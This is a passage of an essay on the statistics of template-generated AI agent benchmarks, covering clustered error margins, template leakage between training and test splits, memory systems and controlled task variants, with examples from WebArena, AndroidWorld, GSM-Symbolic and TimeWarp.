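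That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the ordinary margin. A clustered margin can still help test how much a result depends on a few templates. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to the same safety facts in different interfaces, used it this way. Its main findings stayed stable when the analysis resampled 43 template families as clusters, and when it left out each family in turn.

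### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most people read a benchmark to find out which agent is better, and the margin of error on each score can mislead them because both agents attempted the same tasks. If the builder happened to write many hard templates, both scores fall, and the gap between them may hardly change.

Suppose agent A solves nine of the ten instances of an easy template and one of the ten instances of a hard one, while agent B solves eight of the easy instances and none of the hard ones. Each agent's success rate is 80 percentage points higher on the easy template, so its overall score depends heavily on the mix of templates. But A leads by 10 points on both templates, so a different mix would change both scores without changing the gap between them.

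The clustering that matters for a comparison is therefore the clustering of the differences. Miller's formula for this case subtracts B's score from A's on every task and adds up the products of the deviations within each cluster, as before:

SE(difference) = (1/n) √[ Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_{i,c} − d̄)(d_{j,c} − d̄) ].

Here d_{i,c} is the difference on task i in cluster c, and d̄ is the average difference. The sum now includes each task paired with itself, so the ordinary standard error doesn't need a separate term. When all templates have the same size, an easier method gives nearly the same answer, which is to compute the difference for each template and treat those k numbers as the data.

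The differences have their own ρ. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it directly as the share of the variance of the paired differences that lies between clusters, which in that experiment are repeated runs of one task. It may be much smaller than the ρ of either agent's scores. In DiagnosticIQ, the two p-values for the top two models imply a design effect of about 5 for the difference between them, compared with about 12 for each model's own score. (These are again calculations from the published figures.)

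The ρ for the differences between two agents' scores can also be larger than the ρ for their separate scores. If B is a copy of A with extra training on one kind of task, its whole advantage may come from a single template. The differences are then zero for almost all tasks and large in one cluster, and using a ρ estimated from the separate scores could make the improvement look far more general than it is.

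The spread of the template differences also limits how small a gap a benchmark can detect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* uses a standard formula for the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. Applied to k template differences with standard deviation s, the formula gives about 2.8 × s/√k. With 69 templates and an invented but plausible s of 20 points, the smallest detectable gap is 6.8 points, while many leaderboards rank models on gaps of one or two points.

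### Averaging over tasks or over templates

A success rate gives every task the same weight, so a template with many instances has more influence than a template with few. The alternative is to calculate a success rate for each template and then average those. With uneven templates, the choice can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, there are ten tasks from three templates:

| | Look up a customer (8 tasks) | Fork a project (1 task) | Post a question (1 task) | Average over tasks | Average over templates |
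|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 solved | 0 solved | 0 solved | 70% | 29% |
| Agent B | 2 solved | 1 solved | 1 solved | 40% | 75% |

Agent A is good at looking up customers and failed every other task. Whether it is the better agent depends on how much weight customer lookup should have, and the benchmark may include eight instances of it only because eight phone numbers were easy to find.

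Reweighting the questions changed a real ranking in DiagnosticIQ, although the questions there were grouped by type of equipment. Air handling units account for 58% of all its questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 76.6% and GPT-5.4 third with 75.3% when every selection question counted equally, but GPT-5.4 was ahead of Gemini, 72.1% to 70.8%, when each type of equipment counted equally. De Silva and colleagues suggest a balanced score that averages over rules within each type of equipment and then over the types. This score also puts GPT-5.4 second.

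Averaging over templates has two drawbacks. First, a template with one instance gets a success rate of 0% or 100% from a single attempt, and that rough figure counts as much as a rate based on ten attempts. This wastes information when ρ is close to 0, but matters little when ρ is close to 1, because extra attempts at the same template then add almost nothing. Second, weighting templates equally is as arbitrary as weighting tasks equally, unless the templates are about equally common or important in real use.

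When every template has the same number of instances, as in WorkBench and *AstroMemBench*, the average over tasks equals the average over templates. WebArena's templates differ in their number of instances, and *WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark, reports averages over templates.

WebArena's human score is an average over templates, while its agent scores are averages over tasks. Five graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and succeeded on 78.24%, or 133 tasks. Zhou and colleagues scored the agents on all 812 tasks, so templates with more instances counted for more. The human score also leaves out 71 of the 241 templates, and its standard error is about 3.2 points even if it made no difference which student did which task.

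None of this mattered when people scored 78% and the best agent 14%, but it does for an agent scoring in the seventies. If that agent is good at the largest templates, it could pass the human score without being better than the students at the tasks they attempted. Running the agent on the same 170 tasks as the students would remove the difference in weighting and allow the comparison to use paired differences.

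## How agents gain from meeting the same template twice

Clustering makes a success rate less precise without raising or lowering it. But shared templates can also raise the rate if an agent has practised on one instance of a template before being tested on another.

WebArena has no training set, so researchers who want to train an agent on it have to split the 812 tasks themselves. An agent that has looked up one customer by phone number in training already knows how to look up another in the test. It has never seen that exact task, so its success is legitimate in a narrow sense, but the test score will overstate its general skill with websites.

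### How a random split divides a template

Suppose a researcher puts a share f of the tasks into the training set at random. A test task from a template with m instances has m − 1 siblings, and each sibling has a chance f of being in the training set. The chance that at least one of them is there is

1 − (1 − f)^(m − 1).

For a template with four instances and a 70/30 split, this is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. With three instances it is 91%, and with two it is 70%. Only a template with a single instance is safe. (The formula treats the siblings as independent, which is nearly exact when there are hundreds of tasks.)

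With a smaller training set, a test task is less likely to share a template with a training task. *EnvHarness* (2026) trains on 20 tasks from each of WebArena's site categories and tests on the rest. With five categories, that puts about 12% of the tasks in training. If they were chosen at random, a test task from a template with four instances would have about a one in three chance of sharing that template with a training task.

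Balancing the split in some other respect, such as difficulty, doesn't stop training and test tasks from sharing templates. *CORE* (2026), a method for training agents on their own successful attempts, divides VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark whose tasks involve images, 70/30 within each level of difficulty. The stated aim is to test generalisation to "unseen tasks". The test tasks are unseen, but the agent may have trained on other instances of their templates, because the procedure doesn't keep a template's instances together.

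### MAG: 159 familiar templates and 15 new ones

Most papers don't report how much of their test set shares templates with training, but *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does. In this benchmark, the agent completes a WebArena task and writes an instruction for a human user at every step. The benchmark contains 581 WebArena tasks that a strong earlier agent had solved, with 407 for training and 174 for testing. Of the test tasks, 159 share a template with at least one training task.

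Gan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate recorded solutions. It then went through reinforcement learning, attempting training tasks and having whatever it did in successful attempts strengthened. Because the model rarely succeeded at first, the team also had it learn from successful runs by GPT-5.5. This second stage raised the number of solved test tasks from 12 to 23. The table divides the test tasks by whether their template also appears in training. Some of its counts were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

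| Model | Template also in training (159 tasks) | Template not in training (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B before reinforcement learning | 11 solved (6.9%) | 1 solved |
| Qwen3.5 9B after reinforcement learning | 22 solved (13.8%) | 1 solved |
| GPT-5.5, without training on MAG | 58 solved (36.5%) | 7 solved |

The whole net gain came from familiar templates. The 15 other tasks don't seem to be harder, since GPT-5.5 solved nearly half of them.

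Solving only one of 15 tasks from new templates doesn't show that the model learned only the familiar templates, because the sample is too small. Reinforcement learning doubled the success rate on familiar templates. If it had also doubled the rate on new ones, we would expect the model to solve about two of the 15. A model with a true success rate of 13.8% on new templates would solve one or none of 15 tasks about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for one success in 15 runs from 0.2% to 32%, which includes both complete failure to generalise and a higher success rate than on the familiar templates.

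The 15 tasks are also an unusual sample. As the formula implies, most are in this group because their templates have only one or two instances, and such templates may differ from the rest.

Gan and colleagues say that the group is too small for firm conclusions and that readers should treat the training results as largely generalisation within templates. This reading is right because 91% of the test tasks use familiar templates, so the overall score of 13.2% gives very little information about how well the model would do on new ones.

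### Rules written for known tasks

An agent can benefit from repeated templates without any training if its developers have read the tasks. The best-known case is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard in mid-2024 with 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined this result and found that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the specific tasks in WebArena.

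For example, several of the forum tasks require the agent to open a user's profile. STeP's rule is to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, which works for any name in the template. The rule would fail if the site changed its address format, but WebArena's sites never change. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may call such rules dozens of times in one task, so small risks add up. If each of 30 calls had a 1% chance of failing, the agent would fail about a quarter of its tasks.

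They don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating. The developers wanted to show how to combine procedures for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and the design suits that purpose. The problem arises when someone uses the leaderboard to choose an agent for other work on the web.

Kapoor and colleagues make benchmark builders responsible for preventing shortcuts, because it is easier to design one benchmark without them than to inspect every agent for them. Builders need only hold out new samples of the same problem if the benchmark supports claims about one narrow kind of problem, but they should hold out entire tasks, preferably in secret, if it supports claims about a whole domain such as web browsing. Of the eight benchmarks they classed as domain-wide, only one had a suitable held-out set or planned to add one.

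### Memory carried from one test task to the next

Some agents learn during the test. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent the WebArena tasks for each website one after another. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded. If it had, the system extracted a "workflow", a short list of steps with placeholders such as {product-name} in place of specific details, and added it to the agent's instructions for later tasks.

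Such a workflow is very close to a template. The benchmark builder made the tasks by filling slots with values, and the memory system removes those values. If the agent solves one instance, the resulting workflow should fit most other instances.

Template-generated benchmarks give an agent many chances to reuse what it learned from an earlier task. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so in any order, 571 of them (70%) follow at least one other task from the same template. In WorkBench, which has ten tasks for each of 69 templates, the figure is 90%, and in a benchmark with one task per template it is zero.

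Wang and colleagues saw the problem and ran a second test on 197 tasks, with no more than one from each template.

| Agent | All WebArena tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent without memory | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| STeP | 33.0% | 32.1% |

The gain from memory falls from 20.5 percentage points to 12.7, which suggests that nearly two fifths of it came from repeated templates. The true share may be smaller, because the 15.0% score for the agent without memory doesn't match the paper's results by website, which range from 14.8% to 25.5% and average about 19%. With 19% as the baseline, the gain on all tasks is about 16.5 points, and only about a quarter of it disappears. Neither fraction is precise, because each score on the 197 tasks has a margin of error of around 6 points either way.

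Most of the gain remained in either case, so the workflows help across templates too. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens on the map site. The agent first learns a workflow for finding a place by its name. Later, when it has to find a place's zip code, it uses that workflow to find the place and adds the remaining steps. The longer sequence then becomes a new workflow.

STeP's score barely changes between the two columns. Using one task per template stops an agent from learning from similar tasks during the test, but STeP's rules were written before the test began. Only templates that its developers had never read would have shown how much its score depends on knowing the templates in advance.

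Workflows seem to help less now that models are better. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retested Agent Workflow Memory with three newer models on 684 WebArena tasks and found that the method changed the success rate by between −0.9 and +3.6 points. Perhaps these models could already work out most of the routines without help.

Ouyang and colleagues' own system stores more general advice, drawn from failures as well as successes, and it raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 points. These results combine gains within and across templates, so they don't show how much the system depends on repetition. Ouyang and colleagues cite 29 tasks that span several websites as evidence that the advice transfers, but each model completed only one or two more of those tasks with the system than with no memory.

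In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a shared store of successful runs by many different models, which any agent can search while it works. For 47 test tasks, the store held at least one run from the same template. Agents solved 27.7% of these tasks when they could retrieve only runs from the same template, 19.1% when they could retrieve only runs from other templates, and 29.8% when they could retrieve any run. The difference between the first two figures is in the expected direction but amounts to only four tasks.

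In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added successful runs of the test tasks to the store. One small model, GPT-OSS 20B, solved 16.6% of the tasks without the store, 20.0% with the ordinary store, and 40.4% when the store included solutions to the same tasks. The team leaves such runs out of its main results. A memory system that included them by accident would appear several times as useful as it is.

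### Keeping whole templates on one side

Splitting the tasks by template fixes the problem with a random split, because all instances of a template then go into the same set.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 437 VisualWebArena tasks and tested it on 201 from other templates. They left out tasks that change the websites, because parallel attempts would have interfered with one another. They were studying a training method that rewards a model for predicting the page that will follow an action. To find out whether correct predictions made the method work, they replaced the reward with a coin flip in one version.

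The gains were small. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, and the number of tasks that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80. The 95% interval for that second increase is 1 to 19 tasks, but it was calculated as if the tasks were unrelated. Some of the 201 tasks share a template, and accounting for that might well widen the interval to include zero.

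If the increase is real, familiarity with the test templates can't explain it. The random reward also carried no information about how to solve any task. Che and colleagues found that the trained model got stuck less, and the share of its steps that repeated earlier actions fell from 57% to 46%. Repeating itself less is a general habit that could help with almost any task.

Dividing by template makes the test stricter, but the score is less precise if results vary a lot between templates, because the test covers fewer of them. Thirty per cent of WebArena's 241 templates is about 72, while a random 30% of its tasks would include instances of more than half of the templates. Dividing by template also doesn't remove other kinds of familiarity. Che and colleagues divided the templates within each website, so the model had practised on the same sites it was tested on.

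### Is reusing a procedure a skill?

Office workers learn routines and reuse them, and this isn't considered cheating. Wang and colleagues designed their workflows with this kind of reuse in mind. An agent that handles refunds for a shop will see the same request every day with a different order number, and its owner would want it to remember what worked. Reuse can also save money. In tests with two models, Kim and colleagues' shared store reduced the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used per solved task by 11% to 34%.

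Some researchers therefore create the overlap deliberately. On one web benchmark, *SkillHarness* (2026), a system that collects skills for computer-use agents, trains on tasks selected to cover as many templates as possible. On one of its benchmarks, the memory system *Mem-π* (2026) trains on 20 versions of each template and is tested on ten others. Both choices suit an agent that will repeat the same jobs with new details.

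I would not expect anyone to dispute that this skill is useful.

The disagreement is about how to interpret a score when tasks overlap in this way, which depends on how often jobs repeat. A benchmark's builder sets this rate by deciding how many times to fill each template. The same memory system would probably look better on WorkBench, where 90% of tasks follow another task from the same template, than on WebArena, and neither rate comes from a study of real work. A company whose jobs rarely repeat would gain much less from the system than the scores suggest.

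A benchmark builder can also measure reuse directly. *MemoryArena* (2026) consists of hand-written tasks in linked parts, in which the agent needs what it learned in the earlier parts to complete the later ones. Because this reuse is part of the design, nobody has to guess how much of the score comes from it. Agents with nearly perfect scores on older tests of long-term memory did poorly on *MemoryArena*.

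Each way of dividing the tasks answers a different question:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Solutions to the test tasks in the store of Kim and colleagues | The agent can follow a solution it has been given |
| The slot values | Most of the test tasks of Gan and colleagues | The agent can repeat a known procedure with new details |
| The template | The test tasks of Che and colleagues | The agent can do new jobs on familiar websites |
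| The website | A shop or forum absent from training | The agent can find its way around an unfamiliar site |

Researchers can report separate results for new versions of the training tasks and for kinds of task held out of training. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) does this with WorkArena, where each template is a kind of office job, using 24 kinds for training and holding out seven for testing. If a method improves results only on new versions of the training jobs, it has taught the agent only those 24 kinds of job.

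### Leaks between hand-written tasks

Writing every goal separately removes the shared template, but the tasks may still share a website. STeP's rule for opening a profile would work for any goal on that forum that involves a user, whoever wrote the goal. An agent that has learned where a shop keeps its order history can use this in dozens of differently worded tasks. Software benchmarks have a similar problem. *EnvHarness* trains on 100 problem reports from one part of SWE-bench and tests on 407 others, but an agent may still be tested on a project it learned to navigate in training.

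Tasks can also have very similar goals without sharing a template. *MTRouter* (2026), a system that chooses a model for each step of a task, splits the science simulation ScienceWorld by whole task types. The training types include finding the living thing with the longest lifespan, and the test types include finding the one with the shortest. Two numbered versions of a task about life stages are also split between training and test. The paper calls the test types "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data, but an agent that can find the longest lifespan needs to change very little to find the shortest.

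Keeping whole websites out of training is a stricter test, but a lower score on new sites doesn't prove that an agent relied on familiarity, because those sites may be harder. Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks from many real websites, has one test set for new tasks on familiar sites and another for new sites. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, an agent with no memory chose 40.3% of steps correctly on the first set and 31.7% on the second. It had not trained on either, so the drop must come from differences in the tasks and sites. A fairer check is to run trained and untrained agents on both sets and see whether training helps equally on each.

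Related tasks are easier to identify in template-generated benchmarks. WebArena records which template each task came from, so anyone can divide the tasks by template or count the overlap afterwards, as Gan and colleagues did. A hand-written benchmark has no such labels, so a researcher has to find similar tasks by comparing the goals, the actions that solve them or the results of many agents, and any pair the researcher misses will look like two unrelated tasks.

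## What repeated variants reveal that single tasks cannot

When an agent completes a task once, it may have a procedure that works for all similar tasks, or that instance may have been easy. A benchmark with one task per goal can't distinguish these explanations. The best argument for templates is that they provide several instances to compare, regardless of how they affect the precision of a score.

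When each goal is tested with a single task, some goals get an easy instance and others a hard one, and this luck largely cancels out in the overall success rate. Single tasks can therefore be used to estimate how often an agent succeeds across many goals, but not how dependably it achieves any one of them.

### Two agents with the same average

Two agents with the same average success per template can differ in how dependable they are. The share of templates where an agent solves every instance shows this difference.

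In this invented example, there are ten templates with four instances each:

| | Templates 1 to 5 | Templates 6 to 10 | Average success per template | Templates fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 on each | 0 of 4 on each | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 2 of 4 on each | 2 of 4 on each | 50% | 0% |

If the benchmark had only one randomly chosen instance of each template, both agents would have an expected score of five out of ten.

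Which agent is better depends on the job. A company that wants to automate a routine without checking every result needs agent A, and can use it for five kinds of work. Someone who checks each result anyway may get more from agent B, which is some help with all ten. B's failures are also easier to study, because its developers can compare the instances it solved with those it failed. They might find that it fails whenever the item it needs is on the second page of a list.

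The share of templates fully solved falls as templates get more instances. An agent with an independent 95% chance of solving each instance will solve all three instances of a template 86% of the time, but all ten instances of a larger template only 60% of the time. The measure is therefore comparable only between benchmarks with similar numbers of instances per template. It also counts a template with one failure in ten attempts the same as a template with ten failures.

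### WebArena's 61 templates

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues examined how consistently their agents handled the instances of each WebArena template. Of the 61 templates they plotted, GPT-4 solved every instance of only four, and GPT-3.5 did not fully solve any. From this and the example of the two forking tasks, they concluded that tasks from one template "can present distinct challenges".

The forking tasks support that conclusion, but the count of four fully solved templates doesn't add much. GPT-4 solved only 14.41% of all tasks, so it would rarely have solved every instance of a template even if the instances were unrelated. With three instances, the chance is 0.1441³, or 0.3%. If all 241 templates had three or four instances, which fits the average, we would expect it to fully solve about 0.5 templates by chance. It solved four, so on this assumption the results within templates look more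 alike than chance would make them.

However, the comparison depends on the sizes of the templates, and the paper gives only their average. A template with a single instance has a 14% chance of counting as fully solved, because it needs only one success. About 25 such templates would bring the expected number of fully solved templates to four. A proper test would use the actual size of each template.

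The number of templates with at least one success, 61, is more informative. If GPT-4's 117 successes had fallen on unrelated tasks, they would have covered about 98 templates, again assuming that each has three or four instances. Uneven sizes would not lower this figure by much, since it would still be about 89 if half the templates had one instance and the other half nearly six. Assuming that the plot includes every template with a success, GPT-4's successes were concentrated in far fewer templates than chance would produce.

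Instances of the same template aren't necessarily copies of one another. GPT-4 succeeded much more often on some templates than on others, but it usually failed at least one instance of the templates where it had some success. This pattern would appear if some templates were easier than others and the details of each instance also mattered.

### Variation between instances and between runs

When an agent solves one instance of a template and fails another, the different slot values may be the cause. The failure may also be due to chance, because a language model's choices are partly random and the same agent can fail a task it solved an hour earlier. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, distinguish how reliably an agent solves one particular problem from how well it copes with different problems.

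A single pass through the benchmark can't answer them separately. Let p_i be the agent's chance of success on instance i, and p̄ the average of these chances. The variance of a single result then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of p_i between instances) + (average of p_i(1 − p_i)).

The second part is the variation between repeat runs of the same instance. Running every instance twice is enough to estimate both parts roughly. The share of instances solved both times, minus p̄², estimates the first part.

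Running each instance twice can distinguish between two agents that both have a 50% success rate. An agent that always solves the same half of the instances will solve 50% of them both times. Subtracting the squared success rate gives a variance between instances of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is the entire variance. An agent whose every run is a coin flip will solve only 25% of them both times, so the variance between instances is zero. The first agent needs to improve on particular kinds of instance, while the second needs to become more reliable everywhere.

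*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a mobile phone benchmark with 116 task templates for 20 Android apps, with goals such as sending a text message or creating a calendar event. Before each task, the software fills the template's slots with random values and sets up the phone to match. A seed number controls these values, so testers can repeat exactly the same task or generate a new one.

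With three different seeds, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo solved 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. These scores are no further apart than the ordinary standard error would suggest (4.2 points for 116 tasks and a success rate of 29%), although Rawles and colleagues call the variation significant. The agent's results on at least some templates did change between seeds, because all three scores would have been the same if it had always solved some templates and always failed the rest.

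In a second experiment, the agent attempted a selection of tasks 20 times with the same values and 20 times with different ones. With the fixed values, it failed at tasks that involved adding or editing and rarely succeeded at deleting anything. With new values, it often succeeded at some of the same tasks. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and for editing a note.

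Someone who tested only the fixed version would have concluded that the agent couldn't add an expense. Repeating that version 20 times would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Repeat runs can also make an overall score look much too precise. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark with several versions of each task and several runs of each version, then calculated 95% confidence intervals using different sources of variation. Intervals based only on variation between runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Adding variation between versions raised this to 56%, and adding variation between templates raised it to 95%.

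### Six designs for the same websites

Changing slot values may change several things at once, such as the number of steps and the position of a button. A controlled variant changes one known feature and keeps the rest fixed. In TimeWarp, the hand-written benchmark with six versions of each website, only the design changes, while the goals and the sites' data stay the same. The first versions imitate the early web, for example with a search box at the bottom of the page. Version five imitates a modern site with pop-up advertisements.

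Ishmam and Marino gave some models screenshots with a numbered mark on each clickable element, and others the page's HTML. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
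| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| People | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% |

Qwen's success rate with screenshots is eight times as high on the fourth version as on the first. People did equally well on every version, so the old designs don't make the tasks impossible. Qwen can also do some of the tasks on the first version, since it solved 27.8% of them when it received the HTML. The difference must come largely from how it handles the look of the page.

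The two models have similar averages with screenshots, 11.9% for Qwen and 11.0% for Gemma, but Gemma is ahead on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the three newest. If the benchmark had only one version of each site, the model that ranked higher would have depended on which version its builders chose. Each version has only 103 test goals, so the individual gaps are imprecise, but the reversal lines up with the age of the designs.

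D'Oro and colleagues applied the same idea to DigiWorld, their own benchmark of 15 imitation phone apps. They can independently change an app's data, its colours and layout, or the screen on which the agent starts. Each kind of change shifted results by an average of 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of change. No kind was always the most disruptive, so a benchmark that varies only its slot values would miss much of this instability.

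### Changes that should alter the answer

In TimeWarp, a good agent should give the same answer in every version. Other variants test whether the answer changes when it should. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the conditions of their questions about industrial equipment, so "temperature above 80°F" would become "temperature below 80°F". The previously correct repair should then no longer follow from the conditions. They also added "None of the above" as the new correct answer.

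Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose the old answer 63.4% of the time. Each of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on at most 24.0% of the questions, and five kept the old answer on at least 48%. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the general form of a rule instead of working through its conditions.

The result is striking, but it has other possible explanations. A stuck valve can make a room too cold as well as too hot, so an engineer might reasonably suggest checking it in either case. The team checked the altered questions by hand, which should have removed the worst examples. A model may also tend to avoid "None of the above" when a listed repair looks relevant. A tester could measure that tendency by leaving the conditions unchanged and removing the correct repair from the list. If models then readily chose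 "None of the above", their results under the reversed conditions would be much stronger evidence against them.

Rewording a question should not change the answer. When De Silva and colleagues rewrote the symbolic conditions as ordinary sentences, accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models, with losses ranging from 1.8 to 9.6 points.

They also reworded questions and reordered the options in a harder set with ten options per question. Claude's accuracy hardly changed, at 58.7% before and 59.9% after. But it answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly in both forms. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 35%, and if they always agreed, nearly 59%. Claude's consistency was therefore roughly halfway between the two, which the nearly identical averages conceal. (Some of the other published figures must be wrong. Two Mistral models supposedly answered more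 questions correctly in both forms than in the altered form alone, which is impossible.)

### GSM-Symbolic and later tests

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics word problems, and turned them into templates by replacing the names and numbers with slots. Each template was filled 50 times, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. Each question required the same reasoning in every set.

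Gemma2-9B's scores varied by more than 12 points across the new sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was well above the centre of the scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions might have been in the models' training data, and that the models were imitating familiar reasoning steps instead of reasoning.

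A 15-point range between sets isn't by itself a sign of unusual fragility. A model with 80% accuracy on sets of 100 unrelated questions has a standard error of 4 points per set, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed differences are smaller than that, though they do show that the models solved some instances of a template and failed others. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses GSM-Symbolic's statistics as its case study and identifies gaps in the analysis.

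The drop from the original questions to the new ones is a separate result. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested it on 20 of the open models, accounting for clustering by template, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For two of the eight, they found no explanation other than reliance on patterns from the training data.

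A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a model's accuracy stayed the same. With only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. But the larger numbers in the new questions are a serious problem for the original interpretation, because they could lower every model's score, whether or not it had seen the old questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant detail to each question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on these questions.

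*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found a similar drop at first. The original questions with irrelevant details weren't public, so Claude wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 checked whether the added details were irrelevant, and many were not. In one question, three of a basketball player's shots were reclassified from three-pointers to two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score. On the 117 of 945 questions that passed the check, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

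This is strong but not conclusive evidence that ambiguous questions caused much of the original drop. With 117 questions, the rerun can't rule out a small effect. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the details and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two models often disagreed about what was irrelevant. But the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection.

The reversed conditions in DiagnosticIQ and the irrelevant details in GSM-Symbolic have the same weakness, which is that the builder has to know the correct answer to each variant. If a change makes a question ambiguous, the resulting failures seem to show a flaw in the model when the flaw is in the question.

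### New values and familiar procedures

New slot values also make leaked answers useless. Comparing scores on the old and new tasks can suggest how much a leak raised the old score, as long as the new tasks are equally difficult.

D'Oro and colleagues showed how well memorisation alone can score when tasks don't change. They recorded a successful run of each task by a leading model, then wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start in the same state, the script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. On 96 phone tasks from another fixed benchmark, MobileWorld, it scored 41.5% against the model's 32.7%.

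The script can outperform the model because it only has to copy one success. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. In a perfectly repeatable environment, a script that copies that success then works every time.

On DigiWorld, where the data, appearance and starting screen vary, the same kind of script scored 6.9% while the model scored 45.7%. The script's few successes were mostly on simple tasks such as opening the contacts list, where the button is always in the same place. The experiment shows what a memorised solution could achieve, but it doesn't show that the leading models had memorised OSWorld.

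Changing only the slot values gives weaker protection. Suppose the goal is to send 20 dollars to a friend through a payment app. A script that always types 20 will fail when the amount changes to 35. But a slightly better script could copy the amount and name from the instruction and repeat every other action. It could handle any number of new instances without understanding the app, as long as the layout stays the same.

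AndroidWorld's random values prevent an agent from replaying a fixed answer, and they sometimes change the steps, for example when the agent has to scroll to find an item. But there are only 116 templates, so an agent can still learn a procedure for each, much as STeP's developers wrote rules for WebArena. *MAPLE* (2026), which describes a phone agent tested on AndroidWorld, therefore goes too far in treating the random values as a guarantee of "genuine, generalized UI comprehension".

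Changing the site's design as well can reveal that an agent's procedure depends on familiar pages. Ishmam and Marino trained a small model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful runs from the oldest version of the TimeWarp sites. Its success rate rose from 22.0% to 23.0% on that version but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on the modern version five. Testing on the old version alone would have shown only the small improvement.

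*AndroidReality* (2026) also varies how a phone responds to an agent's actions, which lets researchers trace failures to a particular stage, such as reading the screen or carrying out an action.

New values also protect against memorisation only until models train on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their 5,000 generated questions along with the templates, so later models may have trained on them. AndroidWorld and DigiWorld can generate millions of combinations, far more than a model is likely to memorise, but every combination uses a goal that the builders have already written. Testing whether an agent can work out a new procedure requires goals that neither its developers nor its training data already cover, and filling the same template slots with new values can't supply them.

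## How hand-written tasks are made and how varied they are

If no existing template covers a goal, a person has to think of it and write it. Benchmark builders who write every goal by hand do more work in the hope of getting more varied tasks. How varied the tasks are depends on where the writers look for ideas and which drafts they keep.

### TimeWarp's 231 goals

Ishmam and Marino began TimeWarp by listing task categories, such as counting search results or checking a fact, for each of the three websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) and for jobs that span several sites. For each category, they noted what would make it hard for an agent and then wrote separate goals. They tried the goals on the sites to make sure each was possible, and recorded the expected answers. External checkers verified the results.

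Some of the goals are unusual. In one, the agent must check whether a particular T-shirt contains polyester. If it does, the agent must look up polyester in the encyclopedia and name the clothing brands mentioned there. Otherwise, the agent must reply with a set phrase. This goal would make a poor template because few other combinations of product, material and article would work.

The categories also produce goals that resemble each other. One goal is to find how many sound bars the shop sells for under 150 dollars, and another is to find how many news articles a search for Richard Stallman returns. Both require a search and a count. When the team later wrote the checkers, it divided the 231 goals into batches so that no batch contained "a block of near-identical tasks", which suggests that some of the goals were alike.

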